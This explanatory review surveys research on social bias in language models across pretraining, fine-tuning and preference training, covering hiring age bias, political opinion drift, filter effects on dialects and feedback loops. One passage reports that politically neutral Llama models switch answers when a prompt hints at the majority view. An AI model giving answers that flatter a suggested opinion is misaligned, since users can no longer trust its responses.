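In the other half of the stories, the prompt stated the person's gender. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men, but post-training reversed this order. Stories about men became more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 standard deviations after SFT, but did not differ significantly from the base model's after DPO and RLVR. Counting women would miss this change, because they appeared more often even though the stories about them were more uniform than those about men.

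### Age bias in hiring

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers. Each model received a job vacancy and two candidate profiles, and chose whom to call back for an interview. The researchers varied one candidate's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations and collected 121,600 decisions from each model they tested, putting each candidate first half the time.

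Post-trained models were 3.6 per cent less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. The researchers traced the change to a training stage only for Olmo 3, whose age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Because this result comes from one developer's model, it doesn't show that SFT caused the shift in the other seven.

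SFT was also the stage at which Olmo 3 improved most at choosing candidates whose skills and experience fitted the job. The two results may be related. A base model that has not learned to follow instructions may choose almost at random, which would show neither competence nor bias. Once the model can compare candidates, any association it has between age and ability can affect its choice. SFT may therefore have exposed a bias learned in pretraining, instead of or in addition to teaching a new one. The study cannot separate these possibilities, and neither can the earlier hiring experiments, in which group membership also mattered more after post-training.

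The shift matters more because so many models share it, so an older applicant rejected by one employer's model could not rely on a different model at the next employer to decide differently. Bone and colleagues found that every base model rejected the same 5.6 per cent of candidates. For the post-trained models, the figure was 17.3 per cent, ranging from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. Much of the increase probably comes from the models agreeing more about who is qualified, but the researchers attribute the inequality between groups mainly to age.

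### Opinions change most during SFT

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues asked which training stage determines the opinions a model expresses. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to checkpoints of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

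SFT changed the answers quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the stage. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions and answers, hardly made it more neutral and instead raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

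The preference training that followed had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tested PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, as well as DPO and its variant SimPO, all on a popular dataset called UltraFeedback. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed much the same opinion. If both answers in a pair support immigration and one is just better written, the model learns something about writing but almost nothing about immigration. When the researchers built pairs whose answers differed in opinion, preference training could change the opinions the model expressed, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

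SFT usually had the largest effect, but preference training also changed answers. On climate change, SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than Alpaca did on immigration. It would therefore be a mistake to skip testing after preference training.

A different kind of experiment supports the explanation about contrasting pairs. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide between requesting a harmless task and a harmful one. A neutral model should predict heads and tails equally often. The Instruct version of Olmo 3.1 stayed close to neutral through SFT but clearly favoured whichever side led to the harmless task after DPO. The Think version of Olmo 3 went through the same sequence of stages but never developed this preference.

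The two versions differed in their preference data. According to Nguyen, the Instruct pairs ranked chat responses, while the Think pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning. A preference for harmless tasks is not a social bias, and other differences between the two versions could have contributed. But the comparison is a reason not to assume that the DPO stage has a typical effect. A reviewer needs to know how the chosen and rejected answers differ.

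### An experiment that controlled the data

All these studies used largely unaltered training data, so they could not show how a given imbalance would affect the model. Liu and colleagues were able to measure this by setting the imbalance themselves. Besides the 200 political survey questions described earlier, they used 156 questions that divide people by education and 104 that divide them by religion. For each topic they made eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the opinions from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

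They then trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along five paths. Every path began with SFT, which also taught the models to answer in the required format. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model gives several answers to the same question and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To isolate the final stage, the researchers normally used evenly split data in all earlier stages, so that the model entered the final stage with almost no preference.

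Half of the test questions were effectively reworded training questions. On these, every model on every topic leaned further towards the majority opinion than its training data did. This amplification was strong when the training path ended in SFT or DPO and weaker when it ended in GRPO. The choice of path made more difference than the choice of model or topic. The effect persisted when the random seed or prompt wording changed, and when ordinary training tasks were mixed in.

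On the remaining questions, which the training had not covered, the models also moved towards the majority opinion, but by less than expected from the data, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70 per cent of the examples. A one-sided dataset can therefore shift a model's opinions on subjects that a reviewer would not find in the data. However, Liu and colleagues found amplification in their strict sense only on the covered questions.

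GRPO's weakness may come from how it learns. If all the sampled answers to a question are the same, none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. DPO makes a model more confident, and so less varied in its answers, which could be why DPO followed by GRPO amplified bias the least. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly.

In this experiment, GRPO trained the model on opinions. RLVR often uses GRPO too, but most of its tasks are maths and code, where opinions hardly come up, so the result doesn't show that RLVR is safe. The closest parallel to the experiment in practice is the part of reinforcement learning in which another model grades ordinary chat.

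### Which later stages can undo a preference

Developers often hope to correct a bias in the next training stage. Liu and colleagues tested this on eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B that SFT had given political leanings, from entirely one side to almost entirely the other. They varied the data in the last stage of each path and looked for a mixture that would make the model agree equally with both groups again.

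| Path | Amplification | Can the last stage restore balance? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT again | Strong | Yes, from any starting point, with a mixture between 40–60 and 60–40 |
| SFT, then DPO | Strong | Needs a clear majority of opposing opinions if the initial leaning is extreme |
| SFT, then GRPO | Weak | About as well as DPO, except from the most extreme starting points |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | Sometimes impossible with any mixture; the initial leaning persists most |
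| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | Strong | Sometimes impossible with any mixture |

The amplification ratings come from the main experiment, in which the first path had only one round of SFT.

Balanced preference data did not produce a balanced model under DPO. When a model already leaned strongly to one side, its lean changed little. A reviewer who inspected only the preference data would have seen an even split, so the review also has to test the model before DPO begins.

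SFT and DPO gave the most predictable control over a preference, but they also exaggerated imbalances the most. GRPO's resistance to amplification and its difficulty in removing a preference could well have the same cause. A model that always gives one group's answer never produces the other answer, so training cannot reward it.

Even a successful correction may not last. Liu and colleagues took models that agreed more with Democrats after three stages of training and trained them further on Republican answers. This switched 28 per cent of Democratic answers to Republican ones in models that had favoured Democrats since the first stage, but 83 per cent in models where later stages had reversed an initial Republican leaning. Two models can pass the same bias test but respond very differently when a customer fine-tunes them, which is a reason to keep the results from earlier checkpoints as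 well as the final score.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies used sentence-pair tests to measure associations stored in the model, stories and hiring decisions to measure its behaviour, and survey questions to measure the opinions it expresses. These may not change together. Liu and colleagues ran three social-bias benchmarks on their models and found that the scores did not consistently follow shifts in the same models' opinions.

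The gender results show how a model's behaviour can change while its association between jobs and gender remains. Suppose post-training makes a model more likely to write "she" about everyone. Its stories about secretaries become more stereotyped and its stories about carpenters less so. A test that counts stereotyped choices across both kinds of job might show no change, because these effects offset each other. But a user who asks for ten stories about scientists would notice that nearly all of them are about women. Yahia and colleagues can therefore be right about the differences between jobs, and Gadhia and colleagues about the overall gender balance.

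This explanation is plausible but unproven. The sentence-pair results come from OLMo 2 and the story results from the first OLMo and Olmo 3, so differences between the models could account for some of the disagreement. Running all three kinds of test on the same set of checkpoints would settle the question, and would take fairly few resources because the checkpoints are already published.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing must happen during pretraining. Their evidence supports this for stored associations but not for behaviour, since post-training moved the female share in the first OLMo's texts by more than 35 points. If a developer is concerned about whom a recruiting model shortlists, the SFT data and preference pairs deserve at least as much scrutiny as the pretraining text.

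### Where the preferences came from

People mostly did not do the rating for DPO in these studies, so the rise in bias after it is hard to attribute to human raters' tastes. Thaler and colleagues describe the first OLMo's preference data as "distilled", which means that the judgments came from another AI model. The data was a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, which Bhatia and colleagues also used. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers marked the larger model's answer as preferred over the smaller one's. Liu and colleagues did start from human opinions, but they turned survey responses into labels instead of asking people to compare two answers written by a model.

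These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether human raters amplify or restrain bias, but they show that preference training can increase bias without any human rater. In such a pipeline, hiring more diverse raters would have no effect. The decisions humans can oversee are which model acts as the judge, what instructions it receives and which of its judgments go into the training set.

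## Reviewing the pretraining text

Models acquire most of their stereotyped associations early in pretraining, so the pretraining text is the natural place to look for the cause. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, but people can review the choice of sources, the filtering rules, samples of documents, counts of which words occur together, and the documentation. A bias obvious in one of these may not show up in the others.

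### The choice of sources

Most pretraining text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a collection of 365 million documents filtered from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so machine translation probably produced the English text of many of them.

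About half of the pages in a sample of C4 were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, India hosted 340 and Nigeria 3, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap.

A list of sources can suggest whose writing is missing, but reviewers learn little from it about what the included pages contain. Dodge and colleagues also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned certain ethnic groups. They found that 73.2 per cent of these words were positive near "Jewish", compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The gap shrank to 4.5 points in New York Times articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles. A developer could therefore reduce this bias by choosing different sources, but that might worsen another bias. Dodge and colleagues expected that controlling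 many biases at once in this way would be very hard.

### Filter rules and what they remove

A filter is a program that selects which documents to discard. Its rules are often short enough to read in full, but a reviewer can't reliably predict from them what the filter will remove.

C4's creators deleted every document that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting them. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents and 21 per cent of the tokens. The share of tokens was probably larger because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by topic, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

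The list also removed dialects unevenly. It deleted 42 per cent of the documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those labelled as White-aligned English.

The size of this difference is uncertain, because the classifier was trained on tweets and was often wrong about web pages. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English judge 1,054 C4 texts that the classifier had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50 to 60 per cent, but in only 23 per cent of those to which it gave a probability above 90 per cent. Many of the wrongly labelled texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. But Deas and colleagues also used a separate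 tool that detects grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running". Every feature they tested was less common after the blocklist had run, which supports the direction of the earlier finding.

Developers also filter for quality, which can favour writing from wealthier areas. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest on its own. A doubling of local home values, for example, raised a school's average score by one percentage point.

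The filter's scores had little to do with accuracy, and articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their study shows whose writing scored higher but not how much the filtering would change a model.

Quality filters are also a poor way to remove harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a filter that removed 45 per cent of all sentences but only about 31 per cent of those that other filters classed as harmful. By these figures, filtering increased the share of harmful sentences in the text.

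More recent filters have the same problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, covering language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to discard African American English than mainstream English. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters, including the C4 word list, on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61 per cent of those mentioning women and 47 per cent of those mentioning men. Rates in ordinary text would be far lower, because this comparison leaves out every sentence that passed all four filters. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, so the effect depends on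 which words are on the list.

### How many documents a reviewer has to read

Suppose that a harmful pattern occurs in 1 document in 10,000. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains no example is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000 documents.

Dividing 3 by a pattern's frequency gives roughly the number of randomly chosen documents a reviewer would need to read for a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once. For a pattern that appears in 1 in 10,000 documents, that is 30,000 documents. C4's documents average about 430 tokens, so one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 18 weeks of full-time reading. If the reviewer found nothing, the pattern would probably be rarer than 1 in 10,000, but it could still appear in thousands of C4's documents.

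Some kinds of text are much rarer than this. In RedPajama, a large collection, the dialect classifier labelled only 0.007 per cent of documents as African American English, so a reviewer would have to read about 43,000 documents to have the same chance of seeing one. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of pages selected for their educational value, the reviewer would have to read about 330,000.

Even a reviewer who finds relevant documents may not see a skew, because it only shows up across many documents, just as a skew in a model's output only shows up across many answers. With the error rates used earlier for comparing checkpoints, a reviewer needs about 200 documents that mention a carpenter's gender to tell a 60–40 split from an even one. If 1 document in 10,000 does so, a random sample would need about two million documents to include that many, so it makes more sense to search for carpenters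 directly.

Reviewers must also agree on what they are looking for. The three native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed well on whether a text contained features of their dialect, with a kappa of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their fluency did not give them a shared standard for harm. Their kappa on whether a text reinforced stereotypes was −0.02, about what chance would produce.

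Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students review 500 sentences, considering the harm of both removing and keeping each one. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the text that the filters flagged, but this figure doesn't apply to a whole corpus because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students marked some sentences about sex work for removal because the wording presented women as commodities, and wanted to keep others because removal would make sex workers invisible. A developer has to settle such conflicts in the instructions to reviewers, or the outcome will depend on who reads the sentence.

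### Counting words that occur together

Counting can measure a skew that reading cannot. For the earlier results on the first OLMo, Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in up to 100,000 documents for each job title and found that "homemaker" was the most female occupation, at 85 per cent.

The method leaves out a lot. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts that contained both male and female words, so a story about a surgeon and her husband would not have counted. Simple counts also ignore meaning: "It is a myth that Italians are lazy" puts "lazy" near "Italians" just as an insult would. And a count covers only the words that someone thought to look up, so a team that knows nothing about caste will not search for "Chamar".

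### Written documentation

Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. The removed text is the easiest to neglect because it is no longer in the collection. They published C4 both with and without the blocklist applied, which allowed Deas and colleagues, four years later, to examine the list's effect on grammar.

Documentation lets outsiders check decisions they had no part in, but it can only include what somebody measured. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3 because it was not available.

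### Changing the recipe and retraining

A developer cannot learn from an audit of the text how a different mixture would change the model. Yahia and colleagues came closer to an answer by testing 25 models with the same design and training settings but different data recipes. Each model had about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how some changes to the text affected the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotype.

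| Change to the training text | CrowS-Pairs (points) | StereoSet (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma 1.7 | +0.12 | −0.57 |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC by quality | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline by quality | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by educational value | −7.15 | −1.95 |

Removing Reddit, a discussion site with a reputation for crude language, hardly changed the overall scores. It moved the gender scores closer to 50 per cent on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. Applying the same quality filter to two collections raised the CrowS-Pairs score on one and lowered it on the other, while the StereoSet score rose on both. A reviewer could not have predicted these results from the recipes.

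Some of the changes may be noise. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, and Yahia and colleagues tested only one training run per recipe. Among the ten Pythia models described earlier, changing only the random seed could shift the CrowS-Pairs score by more than the quality filter did on either collection. Pythia is a different, smaller model, so the comparison is rough, but it is a good reason not to choose a recipe based on a two-point improvement.

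The filter for educational value is the most promising exception. Yahia and colleagues tested four versions of it on DCLM-Baseline, and all four lowered the stereotype scores on both benchmarks, although some of the drops were small. However, this kind of filter produced FineWeb-Edu, which had the smallest share of African American English (0.0009 per cent) of any collection Deas and colleagues examined. A developer who looked only at the stereotype scores could choose a filter that removes nearly all writing in a minority dialect.

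### An audit of political content

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of four collections used for pretraining or mid-training. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of them breaking ties. The researchers analysed the SFT and DPO data of Olmo 3 in a similar way. They tested the labelling on news articles that people had rated and on documents they had annotated themselves. In their own set, the models identified 81 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

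Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio ranged from 1.66:1 in Olmo 3's mid-training data to about 6.3:1 in its SFT data. Only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents leaned either way, so a reviewer reading at random would see mostly neutral text. Because the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, the true skew may be larger.

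The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions. Another language model classified documents as supporting or opposing positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The trained models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions and 30 times per version. Across the eight issues, the correlation between the data's stance and the model's averaged 0.88. The weakest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia, was not statistically significant.

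These correlations do not establish that the data caused the opinions, and Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal". Each correlation rests on only eight data points, and the pretraining collections were so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's opinions would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. Testing for causation would require changing the political mixture in pretraining, retraining the model and checking whether its opinions shifted accordingly, as Liu and colleagues did for post-training.

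### Whether people notice a skew they are shown

All these audits depended on researchers who knew what they were looking for. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested whether lay people notice a racial skew in training data. In three online experiments, 769 participants saw a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces and photographs from its training data.

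Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes set-ups with a stark racial skew. In one, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. In another, all the faces were white. The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, and most participants noticed no bias. They were more likely to notice it when the system itself made biased mistakes, such as misreading the expressions of Black people but not those of white people. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, mostly when the unhappy faces were Black.

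Paid reviewers with clear instructions might do better. Participants were also asked how the system treated people, so some may have noticed the pattern in the photographs without realising that it would affect the system. But a pattern in a few photographs is much easier to see than a skew spread over thousands of documents. It would therefore be unwise to rely on reviewers to spot an imbalance from a sample of text alone. They should also see counts and the outputs of a model trained on the text, and the team should include people from the groups concerned.

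### Removing, rebalancing or documenting

Removal works best when the harm is visible in a single document. C4's blocklist removed many texts that Deas and colleagues' annotators considered inappropriate for a model to write. But removal cannot easily correct a skew that comes from many documents that are each harmless. Dodge and colleagues also warn that models will perform poorly on text from and about the groups whose writing is removed.

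A careless filter is easy to detect. If a third of the documents it deletes are harmless, a reviewer who reads ten of the deleted documents has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one harmless document. Reading deleted documents, separately for each group the filter might affect, is therefore a much better use of a reviewer's time than searching the remaining text for rare patterns.

Rebalancing addresses skewed frequencies directly by changing how much of each kind of text the model is trained on. It requires a target mix, and the results are hard to predict. When Yahia and colleagues compared mixtures of two collections in different proportions, the StereoSet score rose and fell without a clear trend. There may also be too little good text to add. Raising the share of African American English in C4 from 0.07 to 1 per cent would mean repeating each such document about 14 times. This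 would teach the model a distorted version of the dialect, because about 12 per cent of these documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, and the native speakers judged that half of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by one of its speakers.

Ceron and colleagues argue for documenting the training data rather than balancing it politically, because real neutrality may be unattainable and documentation at least helps people trace a model's behaviour. Documentation takes comparatively little work and removes nobody's writing, but it doesn't make the model less biased and may make people trust it too much. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that signs of racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, raised expectations of fairness and increased trust. A description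 of the data should therefore come with measurements of the model's behaviour.

A developer can document everything, remove text only under narrow rules whose deletions people have checked, and test any rebalancing on small models first. Each mixture needs several training runs with different seeds, and the developer still has to confirm the result on the full-sized model.

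## Reviewing fine-tuning data written by people and by models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses far less text than pretraining and usually changes a model's expressed opinions most, so an hour of review should achieve more here. Reviewers still can't read everything. At a minute per example, one person would need about 19 years of full-time work to read Olmo 3 Think's 2.3 million SFT examples. The best use of reviewers' time depends on where the data came from, because bias gets past people differently when they write examples themselves, correct labels suggested by a model, or check or select answers written by a model.

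### Why a cleaner base model is not enough

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes learned in pretraining turn into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If so, removing those stereotypes before fine-tuning, for example by cleaning up the pretraining text, should make the fine-tuned model fairer.

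The researchers used RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text rather than writing it. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and separately to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they ran an algorithm that weakened the model's association between gender and jobs as intended, but this hardly changed the finished classifier. It was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise male surgeons from their biographies as female surgeons.

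The fine-tuning data explained much more of the outcome than the pretrained associations did. Steed and colleagues measured the ratio of how often the classifier recognised women in each occupation to how often it recognised men. A 10 per cent increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies corresponded to a 6.5 per cent increase in that ratio. Weakening the pretrained association by as much as the algorithm had done for nurses corresponded to an increase of only 0.5 per cent. For toxic comments, the pretrained associations mattered more than they did for occupations, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

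These are correlations, so the researchers also changed the data directly, removing biographies until each occupation had more equal numbers of men and women. This barely affected the pretrained model's bias. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing the numbers doesn't change the biographies' wording. If the biographies of female nurses describe different work from those of male nurses, the classifier can still learn the difference, which a reviewer who only counts men and women will miss.

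Liu and colleagues later had more success correcting bias with fine-tuning. A second round of SFT on nearly balanced opinions removed any political leaning they had given Llama 3.1 8B, and the same method worked on a Qwen and an OLMo model. One likely reason for the different result is that Liu and colleagues balanced the answers the model was learning to give, whereas Steed and colleagues balanced the people who appeared in the data.

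However, balanced data can leave a model easy to sway. Liu and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt suggesting the opposing group's answer, for example saying that most people choose it. Llama models that were neutral both after SFT and at the end of training switched 13 to 21 per cent of the relevant answers, while models with a consistent leaning switched 2 per cent or fewer. The neutral group had only nine models, but the result is a reason to test balanced models for sycophancy as well.

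### Answers written by people

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to correct GPT-3, then a base model, using only 80 hand-written answers.

They first chose eight sensitive topics, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down how the model should treat each. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history and science, and the other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted topics on which the model had done badly.

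A professional writer answered the questions in 40 to 340 words each, following written guidelines. For each of the ten targeted questions, the writer also received an outline of the answer. The researchers checked the other 70 answers and edited them to fit the agreed positions. After fine-tuning, they tested the model on a separate set of questions, looked for remaining weaknesses and improved the dataset once before the final test.

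Three raters scored each test answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the positions, without knowing which model had written it. For the largest model, the average score rose from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence, from 3.20 to 4.56 on health, and also rose on the other six topics. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

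Good writing alone might have caused some of this improvement. To check, Solaiman and Dennison trained another copy of each model on 100 extracts of carefully edited prose from books and Wikipedia. An automatic toxicity detector rated the output of these copies as less toxic than that of the original models, but more toxic than that of the models trained on the 80 answers written to express particular values.

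The scores are limited evidence about bias. Each topic's average rests on 15 answers per model, and the raters judged whether an answer matched the developers' positions, not whether those positions were fair. An answer that scored near the improved average on abuse could still be harmful. When the test question came from a child describing sexual abuse by a teacher, the model identified the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

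The fine-tuning also introduced new biases. When the researchers had the largest model complete the phrase "Muslims are" hundreds of times, the most common descriptive word changed from "Brotherhood", a reference to an Islamist movement, to "Heterosexual". One of the smaller models now most often described women as "Tomboy". Probably no one could have predicted these biases by reading the 80 answers. The researchers found them by testing the models' associations separately.

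Written guidelines let several people work to the same standard, and a second reader can catch answers that depart from it. But if the guidelines are skewed, the writer and the second reader will both follow them. Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on US and international human rights law and acknowledged that other cultures would choose differently. Someone outside the writing team, preferably from a group the positions concern, should therefore review the guidelines before anyone writes answers.

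Solaiman and Dennison presented this kind of work as relatively low-cost, but *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) describes it as requiring a lot of labour, time and money, and stresses that the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators all matter. Writing 80 answers is cheap compared with retraining a model, but writing a separate set for every culture would be expensive. Solaiman and Dennison's 80 answers were also the whole fine-tuning dataset, and they would probably have much less influence if they were mixed into the millions of examples that developers use today.

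### Suggested labels that people correct

Much training data consists of labels, such as whether a comment is toxic. To save time, developers often have a model suggest each label and a person check it. This creates a risk of automation bias, where the person accepts the model's suggestions too readily, because agreeing is usually less work than disagreeing.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this arrangement with 2,784 online workers in the United States, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures rather than judging bias. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong.

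The researchers varied three features of the task independently, which gave eight conditions, and measured performance on the last seven tables. Four of those tables had a wrong suggestion.

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one | With the requirement, participants accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones; accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent without it |
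| Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Whether the most accurate tenth would receive a £0.75 bonus | No consistent difference |

Requiring a correction made participants more reluctant to reject anything, right or wrong. The effects on right and wrong items roughly cancelled out, and the small difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they spent.

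Two sets of labels can be equally accurate while one is more biased. A reviewer who rejects a correct suggestion adds their own error to the dataset, but one who accepts a wrong suggestion adds the model's error, which the model tends to repeat. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected suggested labels and more random when they worked alone. A model trained on the data learns systematic errors as a pattern, whereas random errors make what it learns less precise.

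The bonus may have failed because it was small and few people could win it, or because participants were already doing their best. Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The sceptics were more accurate and let fewer wrong figures through, although they also rejected more correct ones. Researchers can't randomly assign scepticism, so some other trait could be responsible, but the pattern remained after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Beck and colleagues worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people, may overlook errors when they check AI systems themselves.

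It is uncertain how far these results apply to social bias. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77 per cent of those where a value came from the wrong row or column, but only 31 per cent of those they could see only by understanding the reporting rules. Recognising a subtle stereotype seems closer to applying a rule than to spotting a wrong digit, so reviewers might do badly at it. However, people may pay more attention to unfairness than to carbon accounts.

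### Making suggestions less influential

The simplest precaution is for reviewers to choose a label before seeing the model's suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment does not show how much this would help. A developer can find out by having reviewers label a random sample without suggestions, then comparing those labels, separately for each social group, with the ones they choose when they see suggestions.

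If rejecting a suggestion involves extra work, one person can judge it and another can supply the correction, as Beck and colleagues recommend. Developers can also plant deliberately incorrect suggestions throughout the task and count how many each reviewer catches. The planted errors should include some that favour each group and some that disadvantage it.

Agreement between reviewers is a poor substitute for these checks, because two reviewers who both accept the suggested label "toxic" agree perfectly even if the label is wrong.

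Even careful, impartial correction can leave a disparity. Suppose a model wrongly suggests the label "toxic" for 20 per cent of harmless comments in a minority dialect and 4 per cent of other harmless comments. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors in both groups, the remaining error rates are 6 and 1.2 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 16 percentage points to about 5, but the dialect comments are still five times as likely to be mislabelled. Reviewers would have to catch 94 per cent of the errors in the dialect comments to bring that error rate down to 1.2 per cent. It therefore makes sense to assign more reviewers, including some who know the dialect, to the group where the model makes more mistakes.

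### Training on a model's own output

When a model writes training data, the next model can inherit its biases. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain when those biases grow. In their example, a dataset contains photographs of female health workers, 67 per cent labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. As with the blurred photographs of cooks, a model trained only for accuracy labels every new one "nurse". If people double the dataset by adding photographs the model has labelled, the share labelled "nurse" rises to 83 per cent, and doubling it again the same way raises the share to 92 per cent.

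A model that instead chose labels at random in the proportions of its training data would call 67 per cent of the new photographs "nurse". Individual labels would be less accurate, but the skew would not grow. Language models can work either way, sampling each word according to its probability or using methods that favour the most probable text.

Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how much a bias can grow. Suppose that each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. Let δ be the largest difference between a model's bias and that of the data it was trained on. However many rounds follow,

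total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

If the model exaggerates the bias in its data by at most 2 percentage points (δ) and labels 80 per cent of the new examples, the bias can grow by at most 10 points. If it labels half of them, the limit is 4 points. Without any new human labels, there is no limit. The result assumes that the human labels keep the same distribution and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

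In experiments, some biases hardly grew. Half the pictures in a collection of animals and vehicles showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the model's share of dog labels had risen by less than a percentage point. Gender labels were much less stable. In photographs of activities that the data associated with women, 70 per cent of the people were female, but the first model already labelled 90 per cent as female. After 16 rounds in which models supplied 80 per cent of the new labels, the figure was 97 per cent. When people supplied half of the new labels, it still reached 95 per cent. Labels for activities associated with men became more male at the same time.

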